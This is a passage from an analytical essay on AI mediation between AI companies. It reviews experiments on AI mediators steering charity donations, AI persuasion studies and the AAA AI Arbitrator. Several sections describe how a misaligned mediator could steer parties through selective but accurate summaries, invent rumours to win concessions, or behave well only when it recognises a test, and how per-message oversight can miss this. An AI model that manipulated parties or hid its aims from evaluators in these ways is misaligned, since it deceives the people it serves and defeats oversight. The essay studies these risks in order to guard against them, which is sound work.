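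After the AI mediator spoke, the share of negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't fall significantly with human mediators, or at the moments in unmediated disputes when an AI system would have stepped in. The comparison with unmediated disputes matters because angry people often calm down without help. However, a language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger but hardly at all for sadness or fear.

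The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It spoke only slightly more often, so the difference was mostly in what it said. In one dispute, a human mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. In another, the AI mediator offered two complete packages, one of which included a 20% store credit that wasn't among the issues the parties had come to settle. Adding a new term is useful when talks are stuck, but the AI mediator had also narrowed the discussion to two deals of its own design.

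AI mediators appeared to do better than human ones when the sides had more to gain from a trade, but the evidence falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The human mediators were also untrained, and they earned a bonus only if the dispute ended in a deal, which is the kind of incentive that is a problem in Kydd's model. Professional mediators might have done much better.

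The study wasn't designed to measure steering. Every buyer was an AI model from the same developer as the mediator, so the study can't show whether the mediator would have treated a human buyer differently. That would be worth testing before two companies let one company's model mediate between their AI delegates.

### Dividing real money between charities

The most direct measurement of steering comes from another Google DeepMind experiment. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. They worked in groups of three and considered three of the charities in each of three rounds. Each member privately proposed a split, the group discussed it by text message for five minutes, and then each member proposed a split again. Groups whose final proposals were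 closer together had more influence on the real donations, so participants had a reason to seek agreement.

One study gave 68 groups a different AI model in each round (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) and briefly instructed each model to help the group agree on exact percentages. The other study gave 225 groups one round without AI and one round with each of two versions of Gemini. One version summarised the discussion, while the other looked for problems, such as one person dominating, and asked questions to fix them.

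Parisi and colleagues call all of these systems facilitators, but some of the systems in the first study proposed terms, which makes them mediators. The two versions in the second study were facilitators in the strict sense, because they were instructed to stay neutral. The summariser was not to suggest percentages, and the questioner was not to "lead, persuade, or introduce ideas".

The AI systems didn't significantly improve agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose during the discussion by 29 points without an AI system, 32 points with the summariser and 26 points with the questioner. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the discussions without an AI system ended in complete agreement. The questioner may have slowed some groups down, because it most often spoke up when it judged that people were agreeing too quickly or without giving reasons. An AI mediator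 could still help with a harder dispute, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

The AI systems did seem to change where the money went, though nobody had asked them to. On average, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less in discussions with the questioner, and 3.8 points less in discussions with the summariser, than in discussions without an AI system. A rough calculation, which ignores the extra weight for groups that agreed, suggests that this cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study paid out.

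### How firm is the 5.5-point shift?

Parisi and colleagues report that both shifts are significant at *p* < 0.001, but they describe the analysis of steering as exploratory. They designed the study to measure agreement and examined the individual charities afterwards. Nine charities and two AI systems give 18 comparisons, and about one would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Both shifts remain significant under the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by 18 to give a stricter threshold of about 0.0028.

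A harder problem is that the three members of a group took part in the same conversation. If they all ended up with the same split, they provide one piece of evidence, not three. The paper doesn't say whether its test allowed for this. Each charity came up in about 75 groups under each condition. With that many groups, a 3.8-point difference would reach *p* < 0.001 only if the groups' averages had a standard deviation of about 7 points or less. That seems too small given that some groups gave one charity half the money and another nothing, so the test probably treated each person as a separate piece of evidence.

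In the worst case, where the members of each group agreed completely, counting individuals instead of groups would make the standard error too small by a factor of √3. A result at exactly *p* = 0.001 would then have a corrected value of about *p* = 0.06, which is too high to pass the correction for 18 comparisons. The exact *p*-values may be far enough below 0.001 for the shifts to remain significant, but the published figures don't show whether they are.

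The two AI systems had different instructions, and both shifts were in the same direction for the same charity. But both are measured against the same 75 or so discussions without an AI system, so they don't independently confirm each other. If those groups happened to be unusually fond of the Global Fund for Women, both AI systems would appear to have steered people away from it. The comparisons also use the splits that people proposed after the discussion, so they don't remove chance differences in what people wanted beforehand.

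The first study provides weaker evidence. Gemini appeared to increase donations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare, but every group in that study had an AI system, so the unassisted groups used for comparison come from the second study.

Some steering probably occurred, because there is a plausible way for it to happen. Its size is much less certain, and 5.5 points is likely an overestimate because it is the largest of many differences.

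### How a neutral summary can steer

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the AI systems often repeated the participants' proposals, including extreme ones, and made them seem more official. People tend to stay close to a number they have just heard, and a number seems more reasonable when a neutral party repeats it.

In one group from the first study, a participant had given two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had split everything between the animal charities but said "I can definitely change". The third preferred the animal charities but gave no figures. Gemini repeated both splits and asked whether the group was "firm on focusing solely on animal welfare". The first participant then offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. Gemini formally proposed a 50/50/0 split and invited anyone to argue for a small symbolic share for the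 orphans. All three participants agreed within 40 seconds.

It's impossible to say whether the orphans would have got anything without Gemini. The participants liked animals, and one of them made the decisive concession before Gemini proposed the split. But Gemini treated a tentative position as one of two options, then asked for confirmation several times without testing any compromise between the two options.

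Another transcript shows that a simple mistake can have a similar effect. GPT-5 mini was averaging three people's proposals for dividing money between a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid to Sudan. One participant wrote "go 40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest. GPT-5 mini recorded the rainforest's share as 40, so its combined proposal gave the rainforest 21% instead of about 14%. That error was larger than the shift in donations to the Global Fund for Women, and time ran out before anyone corrected it.

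In an actual negotiation, people would probably catch an arithmetic error like this one, but they would find it much harder to object to a summary that sounds fair. Every sentence in the summary might be accurate, and it could still steer them through which proposals it repeated and in what order. A misaligned mediator could do this deliberately, and its transcript would look much like that of a mediator with no aim of its own.

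### Why the participants didn't object

Participants in the second study preferred having an AI system in the discussion, and many of those who chose one said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were spread about as unequally among group members as without an AI system, and members sent slightly fewer in total, around 14 per round instead of 15.

According to the paper's abstract, participants also trusted the process more under the conditions where steering occurred, but the published survey has no question about trust in the process. Participants' ratings of how well they had been heard averaged 4.5 out of 5 without an AI system and 4.4 with either version. The claim about trust seems to rest on participants' stated preference.

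Even so, the preference matters, because a developer who chose between AI mediators by asking users which they liked would have no reason to reject one that steered them. Parisi and colleagues note that developers already train many language models on this kind of feedback. The participants who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer a discussion without AI. If that holds outside the laboratory, demand for AI mediators may be strongest among the parties with the most to lose from a biased one.

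As with the tilt in Chicken, no group could detect the shift from a single discussion. The researchers could look for it because they had hundreds of discussions and a comparison group. A company that operated a popular AI mediator would have far more data, but it might have no comparable disputes that took place without the mediator.

### Preparing people before they negotiate

Mediators often meet each party privately before the talks begin. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested an AI system in this role with 38 students who were preparing for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students spent eight to ten minutes with the AI system, and 18 spent the same time with a professional human mediator. The system was not to introduce itself as an AI, but it had to say that it was one if a student asked.

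Students' trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI system was better than the professionals at inferring what students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This greater accuracy supports the claim that AI mediators could find deals that people miss. It also means a misaligned system might learn more from a confidential conversation than a party intended to reveal.

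Students also rated the issues as more important after talking to the AI system, by an average of 0.20 points, and less important after talking to a human mediator, by an average of 0.36 points. With so few students this could be chance, but the AI system's frequent affirmations are a likely explanation. About 37% of its messages affirmed something the student had said, roughly twice the rate for the human mediators. Students who keep hearing that their demands are reasonable may become less willing to give them up.

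This mediator may have changed the preferences that the game-theoretic models treat as fixed. The change was probably unhelpful, since people who care more about every issue are willing to concede less. If both AI companies prepared for talks with the same flattering system, each might arrive more stubborn.

Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge students more, and its affirmation rate fell to 17% in a new group of 22 students. Trust no longer rose significantly, although the smaller gain may only reflect the small sample. In the original system, a separate AI critic checked every message before the student saw it. The critic rejected only 2.6% of the messages, because each compliment was harmless by itself. An overseer who approves a mediator's messages one by one could miss steering for the same reason.

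Neither group of students went on to negotiate, so the experiment can't show whether the preparation produced better deals.

### When the other parties are AI systems

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI to play the parties as well as the mediator. *ProMediate* uses six training cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the negotiators, and GPT-4.1 rates how closely they agree. The researchers compared having no mediator, a mediator with simple instructions, and a more elaborate mediator that diagnosed emotional and communication problems. Each cell in the table shows the average gain in agreement, in percentage points, across 30 simulated conversations.

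| How the negotiators behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The elaborate mediator helped most in relative terms when the negotiators were competing, the case closest to an AI race. But both mediators did worse than no mediator when the negotiators wanted to leave difficult topics until later. Perhaps the mediators made the negotiators face their disagreements too soon.

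The researchers also found almost no correlation between the judged quality of a mediator's message and how agreement changed afterwards. They suggest that good mediation sometimes brings out disagreement before resolving it. That may be true, but it makes a bad mediator harder to identify, because its operator could explain every setback the same way.

These simulations can find weaknesses cheaply, but they can't show how far a mediator would steer people, because a language model playing a negotiator may be much easier or harder to influence than a person. They are better evidence about AI delegates, which would be language models in real negotiations too.

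*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such delegates might behave by giving 15 language models 1,535 scenarios based on simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. In 39% of cases across all the scenarios, the models failed to choose the action that was best for everyone combined. Changes to the game improved the results by up to 31%, and adding mediation worked best.

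In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. So even before a mediator became involved, the prospects for a pause might depend heavily on which models the two companies used as delegates. Delegates that respond readily to mediation would help a misaligned mediator as well as an honest one. And a delegate that cooperates in a written scenario may not do so when its company's future depends on the answer.

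### From laboratory disputes to a treaty

The people in these experiments had a few dollars or nothing at stake, and most spent less than an hour on the task. Negotiators for an AI company would have lawyers and technical experts, and could take weeks to examine a draft. That should make crude steering less effective. But they would also discuss hundreds of clauses, and their experts might rely on AI systems to read them.

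The AI systems were also limited. Parisi and colleagues ran their experiment in November 2025 with small, fast models and without extended reasoning, which would have slowed the conversation. More capable models should find better trade-offs and make fewer mistakes like the one over the rainforest. It is harder to predict whether they would steer less, because they would probably also write more convincing summaries.

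None of the experiments with people gave the mediator a hidden aim, so they measure what happens when nobody is trying to steer the participants. Experiments on AI persuasion are a better guide to what a system can do when it tries. A misaligned mediator could still achieve a shift smaller than 5.5 points, since participants might notice a deliberate push and resist it.

The charity experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could secretly instruct the AI system in half of the groups to favour one charity, tell participants afterwards, and count how many had noticed. They could also give human facilitators the same secret instruction, and ask auditors to pick out the biased conversations from the logs. If the hidden instruction moved 6% of the money and most groups noticed, this would suggest that a mediator has little opportunity to steer a group, at least when people can see the whole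 conversation. If it moved 25% and neither the groups nor the auditors could tell, promoting AI mediation would be much harder to justify.

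## Whether mediation skill can be separated from manipulation skill

The AI systems that helped people divide money between charities had no reason to favour one charity over another. A misaligned mediator would have reasons to favour some outcomes, and its chances of steering people towards them depend partly on whether learning to mediate also teaches a system to manipulate. If developers can teach mediation without teaching manipulation, promoters can speed up mediation alone, as differential progress requires.

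Mediation involves at least six skills, and manipulation draws on most of them.

| Skill | Does manipulation need it? | Could a mediator do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting preferences | Yes, to find weak points | No, but a form can do part of the job |
| Modelling what each side believes and fears | Often | Partly, if the parties state their own terms |
| Searching for trade-offs | Rarely | No |
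| Calming anger | Sometimes, to lower a party's guard | Yes, if the parties are calm or never meet |
| Wording proposals | Yes | Mostly, if standard clauses will do |
| Moving a party off a position | Yes, above all | Only if a deal already exists |

Searching for trade-offs is the safest of these, because it's a calculation over terms the parties have already scored and is of little use to a con artist. Eliciting preferences is harder to judge. A company can type its priorities into a form, or it can explain them in a long, sympathetic conversation and reveal more than it meant to. But a conversation can also help the mediator detect bluffs. Krivis (2007), in *The truth about deception in mediation*, describes deception as the raw material of negotiation in lawsuits. A mediator who believes every bluff will miss deals, but seeing through bluffs means learning things the parties chose to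 hide.

A mediator who knows what a company fears can reassure it, but also knows which threats would work. The AI mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* calmed angry sellers, and calm people are probably harder to trick, although they may also be less suspicious. In *Trick or Treat*, the law professors Coben and Love (2010) describe a mediator who relabels a dispute over custody and visits as one about "parenting arrangements". This helps parents cooperate, but a mediator could use the same skill to make permanent AI monitoring sound like a maintenance contract.

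### One dispute, two mediators

Suppose the two AI companies are negotiating over three issues. Each privately divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it cares about each one, and will refuse any deal that gives it fewer than 60 points.

| Issue | A wants | Points for A | B wants | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | Six months | 50 | Three months | 20 |
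| Inspections | Remote meters only | 20 | Visits to data centres | 50 |
| B's safety research | B shares all of it | 30 | B shares none of it | 30 |

Splitting every issue down the middle gives each company 50 points, so both refuse. A mediator that only collects scores and searches for deals can find one that gives each company 65 points, without any persuasion. In that deal, A gets the six-month pause, B gets the visits, and B shares half its research.

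This mediator can still steer the outcome. Both companies would accept any deal in which B shares between one-third and two-thirds of its research, so the mediator can choose to give A anything from 60 to 70 points.

Now suppose B's leaders think they are winning the race and won't accept fewer than 75 points. The best possible deals are worth 130 points in total, so no deal can give B 75 and A 60. The deal-finder reports this and stops. A mediator that also persuades people would ask B's leaders why they want so much. Perhaps they assume that they would lose their lead in a pause, forgetting that A would have to pause too. When the mediator points this out, B lowers its minimum to 65 and a deal becomes possible.

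The mediator could get the same concession by inventing a rumour that the government is about to shut B down for a year. The treaty could be identical, so nobody could tell from the text which method the mediator had used. The mediator could also persuade people to make concessions when a deal was already available. If it persuaded B to accept 50 points in the original dispute, it could give A up to 80, which would double the range of deals it could steer them towards.

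A mediator that finds deals without changing anyone's mind is enough when the parties' existing views leave room for a deal. *AI 2027* describes a harder case, in which American leaders are winning the AI race and so see no reason to stop. If most real races are like that, such a mediator won't slow them much.

### What human mediators do

Human mediators often pressure the parties as well as help them find a deal. In *International Mediation*, Zartman and Touval (1985) used eight case studies to distinguish three roles for mediators: communicator, formulator and manipulator. Beardsley and colleagues later compared much the same roles. In talks over Rhodesia, for example, Henry Kissinger offered economic aid to the white settlers, and Lord Carrington later threatened to shift Britain's support to one side.

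A "manipulator" in this typology is mainly a mediator who uses rewards and penalties, most of which the parties can see. The typology therefore doesn't show that mediators have to manipulate people in the ordinary sense. An offer of aid, for example, doesn't deceive anyone or bypass their judgement, and an AI mediator usually has no aid to offer.

Some of what Zartman and Touval describe involves concealment. They advise mediators to tilt towards one party without seeming to take sides, and to hide the fact that side payments buy agreement by presenting them as part of the general settlement. They also conclude that most of a mediator's leverage comes from the parties' need for a solution, which makes the challenge "primarily one of persuasion". Even a mediator with no resources has to change how the parties see their situation.

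Deception seems to be common in ordinary legal mediation too. Coben (2004), in *Gollum, Meet Smeagol*, writes that sophisticated parties who use mediation repeatedly tolerate mediators' "tricks", while other parties don't know about them. Coben (2015), in *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial*, adds that mediators in lawsuits keep the parties in separate rooms, which makes it easier to tell each one a different story. Coben and Love give some examples of tricks:

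- A mediator presents the other side's offer as her own, because people undervalue offers that come from an opponent.
- A mediator congratulates both sides on a good deal when he thinks only one of them got one.
- A mediator lets a silence drag on because the more stubborn party finds silence uncomfortable.

Coben and Love think mediators can replace some of these tricks with honest methods. Instead of claiming the offer as her own, the mediator can ask whether the party would value it differently if it had come from her. They propose testing any move by whether it helps the parties understand their choices and interests, and whether it would look devious if a party found out about it later.

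They approve of what the mediator Margaret Shaw did in one commercial dispute. During a break, the plaintiff mentioned that he was struggling to pay his mortgage. When the talks later stalled, Shaw reminded him that the money on offer would pay it off. This was true and relevant, and it helped him see the offer differently. But Shaw had to notice a private worry and bring it up at the right moment, and loan sharks use the same skills to find customers.

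Coben and Love warn mediators against assuming that transparency makes a tactic less effective. If they're right, a mediator could give up deception and still help people reach most of the same deals. We can't settle this by looking at human practice, because mediators may deceive people just to save time.

### What makes AI systems persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some subtler methods, including deep canvassing, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

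Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. The models in the 2025 experiments also knew only things like a person's age, politics and opinion on the issue. A mediator may know the worst deal a company would accept, which is probably much more useful.

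*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The debaters included four world champions, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
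|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

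The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the human debaters mostly because they produced more information. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

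This moderately supports separability, because a mediator can collect preferences and search for deals without overwhelming anyone with claims. Negotiators should also be harder to persuade than survey participants. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 among those who knew less. A company's lawyers would know far more about their own treaty than either group knew about the issue.

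Giving someone accurate and relevant facts respects their judgement, so persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation. But in the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive systems were often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were accurate when it was told to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

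The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest mediator might therefore give up very little persuasive power. But it could still steer people by choosing only the true facts that favour one side. Checking facts is still worthwhile, since the participants couldn't do it themselves. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that it had lied (*r* = 0.05).

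When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for political opinions but less so for a treaty, because a mediator only has to keep a company persuaded until it signs.

### Are they different abilities?

Mediation skill could be separated from manipulation skill if they were different abilities, so that a system could have one without the other. This is true of the deal-finder. An ordinary optimisation program could have solved the companies' dispute from their scores, and no amount of improvement would make it able to lie.

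Mediation skill is much harder to separate from manipulation skill in systems that write. The Habermas Machine uses a second model to pick the drafts that a group is likely to endorse. In one of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's opinion. The two systems differ mainly in what the second model has learned to predict, so somebody with the right data could turn a system for finding common ground into a persuader by replacing that model.

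A mediator built on a general-purpose language model also starts out able to persuade. The systems that beat the debaters were general models with a suitable prompt. Unless developers find a way to remove that ability, a conversational mediator will have it even if nobody asks it to persuade anyone.

### Able to manipulate but unwilling

A developer might accept that its AI mediator is able to manipulate people and try to make sure that it doesn't. We rely on the same restraint in human professionals. A good human mediator could probably lie convincingly but chooses not to.

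The persuasion experiments offer some evidence that the two skills can be separated. The models argued for whichever position the researchers assigned, so their aim came from the instructions and not from the skill. Training can also affect honesty and persuasiveness differently. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, while persuasiveness hardly changed.

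But developers can also make a system more manipulative by accident. The researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI may not have been aiming for either change. Rewarding a mediator for every signed agreement carries a similar risk. In the charity experiment, the system that Parisi and colleagues told not to persuade anyone still seems to have steered people.

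Misalignment is a more serious problem because a misaligned system may recognise tests and behave well only during them. Good behaviour in a thousand practice disputes is therefore fairly strong evidence that a system does not make ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence that it is not hiding its aims.

### Leaving the skill little to act on

The remaining option is to restrict what the mediator can say and learn without reducing its abilities. This doesn't require anyone to know its goals, so it could work even against a misaligned mediator.

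The experiments suggest that mild restrictions achieve fairly little. In the 2026 study, limiting the AI to short, slow messages reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. It was still about as persuasive as an elite debater with hours of coaching. Removing the conversation had a similar effect. In 2025, participants who only read a 200-word message from an AI system changed their opinions about two-thirds as much as those who talked with it.

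Checking messages for persuasion before the parties see them would also be difficult. In the jersey dispute, the AI mediator typically did about three things in one message, such as clarifying a point while proposing a trade, whereas a human mediator did one. An overseer who deleted every message containing some persuasion might also delete the useful proposals.

A stricter design would allow no free text. The companies would enter their scores, and the mediator would return a package built from clauses they had already written. In the example above, the mediator could still move ten points between the companies, but it couldn't change either company's limit. It might also need to know less about them, since scores reveal less than training plans do.

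But such a mediator can't help when the parties' views leave no room for a deal. It may also be worse at making people feel heard. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI's messages, participants' ratings fell by about 7 points out of 100 for how well it understood them and by about 12 for how much they had learned.

Of the three ways to separate the skills, this one is most likely to work against a misaligned system, but it gives up some of the deals that make mediation attractive. Relying on good intentions keeps those deals but protects least against a system that hides its aims. A real difference between the ability to mediate and the ability to manipulate would provide both protection and deals, but it seems to exist only in the simplest mediators.

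### What promotion adds if the skill arrives anyway

Promoting AI mediation may not make models much more persuasive, because general models acquire persuasive ability without help from mediation projects. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and developers will build larger models whether or not anyone promotes mediation.

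In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues thought it unclear how far people outside a paid study would choose to sustain long, demanding conversations about politics with an AI system. But negotiators with an AI mediator have to engage with it, because reading its proposals is part of their job. They may talk to it for weeks, and nobody knows whether its influence would grow with repeated conversations.

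Trust may matter even more. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows. A mediator that had settled several small disputes fairly would have that advantage in a later, more important one.

A popular AI mediator would also get practice at persuasion, or at least its developer would get data to train on. In the 2025 experiments, training models to imitate persuasive conversations did little, but training on measured results helped. One model learned to pick out persuasive replies from 56,283 conversations that were labelled with how far each person's opinion had moved. Using it to choose a small open model's replies raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The UK AI Security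 Institute doesn't let researchers share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts labelled with results could be used to train persuasive models. A company whose AI mediator handled thousands of disputes would have a similar collection, showing what the mediator said to each party and what that party then conceded.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some of them surely ask for advice about disputes. Promoting AI mediators for disputes over refunds and rent would therefore add only a little to the access and trust that AI systems already have. Promoting them for treaties between AI companies or governments would add much more, because few AI systems would otherwise hear both sides' secrets in such talks.

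### An experiment on separability

Researchers could measure how much manipulation a system learns when they train it to mediate. They could start with a single open model and train four copies:

- The deal-finder learns only to ask for preferences and search for packages.
- The full mediator learns the whole job, including talking people round, and earns a reward for the points that both parties gain.
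- The persuader learns to change people's opinions.
- The control gets the same amount of training on ordinary conversation.

The deal-finder and the full mediator would then mediate disputes between pairs of people, some with room for a deal and some without. All four copies would also argue for assigned positions, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Finally, each would mediate with a secret instruction to get a harmful clause into the agreement, and the participants would say afterwards whether they had noticed anything. The researchers would have to tell every copy to try its hardest, because otherwise a copy that could manipulate people but didn't by default would look harmless.

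The argument test is feasible. Given the uncertainty in the 2026 comparison between the restricted AI and the coached debaters, about 1,700 conversations per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Testing four copies would take about 6,800 conversations, just over a third of the number in that study.

Suppose the persuader became 2.3 points more persuasive than the control, the gain Hackenburg and colleagues achieved with open models in 2025. If the full mediator gained almost as much, training it to mediate would be close to training it to persuade. If it became no more persuasive but found many more deals than the deal-finder, promoters would have good evidence that developers can improve conversational mediation without making the model more persuasive. If the deal-finder did nearly as well as the full mediator, there would be little reason to build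 the full mediator, which is riskier.

Confirming a finding of no difference would take a larger study. With 1,700 conversations per copy, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate, so the full mediator might still have gained more than half as much persuasiveness as the persuader. Narrowing that margin to half a point would take about 13,000 conversations per copy. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on stronger models, because a small model might be too weak to learn either skill well and so fail to learn manipulation from mediation training.

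## What deployments and incidents show

Records of real use would be better evidence about AI mediators than laboratory disputes are, but as of late 2026 few exist, and none are from a treaty. The year's most informative events involved AI agents that weren't mediating, most of which were taking tests of their hacking skills.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that handles disputes outside the courts, made its AI Arbitrator available on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). A human arbitrator reviews the system's work and issues the award, so the system's own decisions aren't binding. Both parties must agree to use it. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents alone. The association later listed commercial disputes as well.

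According to the association's web page *AI Arbitrator*, the system summarises both sides' claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, and the human arbitrator can change both. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or simply signed it, which makes it hard for them to judge how much the system influenced the award.

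It's too early to say whether the system is fair. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association advertises time savings of 20–25% and cost savings of at least 35%, but it gave the same figures before the launch and attributed them to early testing in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a more optimistic forecast from the association that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50%.

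*The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the system learned from more than 1,500 past construction awards. A lawyer interviewed in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report) worries that these awards contain human biases. If past arbitrators tended to believe builders over their customers, for example, the system might do the same. The human reviewer might not notice, because the draft would look like a normal award.

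In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) also began offering the system's reasoning to one party at a time. Its Resolution Simulator predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case, so a party can plan its strategy before filing. Lawyers have always rehearsed their cases, but they couldn't rehearse with the system that would later draft the decision. If one of the two AI companies could practise privately on a copy of their mediator, it might learn which arguments worked best without tampering with anything.

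### A drafting assistant for one side

Some negotiators may already be using AI to prepare their own side's drafts. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy in talks with the United States over Ukraine, described the practice at a Moscow conference in November 2026. *AI assists in preparing for talks*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes him as saying that a user can ask AI for a draft diplomatic agreement and then ask how it could better reflect Russia's position. He also said that people must check the results every time and that leaving everything to AI would be very dangerous, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*.

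It's unclear whether Dmitriev was describing his own work. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026) reports that he uses AI to prepare draft agreements, but he doesn't say so in the remarks it quotes. The Romanian outlet Gândul notes that he didn't say whether he had used AI in the talks over Ukraine. It also mentions a Reuters report that Russians wrote the document behind an American peace plan in 2025. There is no sign that AI wrote that document, but the episode illustrates how one side's draft can shape a peace plan that another country proposes.

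An assistant like this does less than an AI delegate because it never communicates with the other side. It would have more influence if both sides consulted the same model, which could then push both drafts in the same direction without being asked to mediate or passing secrets between them. This is less likely in Dmitriev's case because he prefers Russian models.

Neither of these systems has all five of the powers that parties might give a mediator.

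| Power | AI Arbitrator | One side's drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing private information | Both sides' filings, but probably few secrets that one side keeps from the other | Whatever its own side tells it |
| Setting the agenda | Partly, since it identifies the main issues for a human to review | No |
| Drafting the terms | Yes, in a proposed award | Yes, for one side |
| Judging whether each side kept the terms | It helps judge whether they kept their original contract | No |
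| Carrying out the terms | No | No |

A system like the Habermas Machine would have even less power in a public consultation. It would write drafts, but it would need little confidential information, and officials would still decide what to do with the result. An AI mediator for the two AI companies would need much more access than any of these systems, so even once these systems have a track record, it will be of limited use for judging that mediator.

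### Has an AI mediator favoured a side?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI mediator or arbitrator secretly favouring one party. In the nearest case, a human arbitrator in Montreal relied on AI to write his award in a dispute between a clinic and a health authority. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

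The award had sided with the health authority, and the judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). But the court objected to how the arbitrator had reached his decision, not to any bias. It rejected a separate challenge to the award's legal reasoning and found that a disputed 90-day notice period was valid, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. As in the border arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia, the flawed process may have produced much the same result as a proper one.

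Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because anyone can look them up. If the AI tool had cited only real cases but left out the ones that helped the clinic, the clinic would have found it much harder to prove that anything was wrong.

The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence of how often bias occurs. As of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator had still issued no awards. Even 300 awards with no bias found would give only about 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%, assuming every biased award would have been recognised.

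### An agent that invented people

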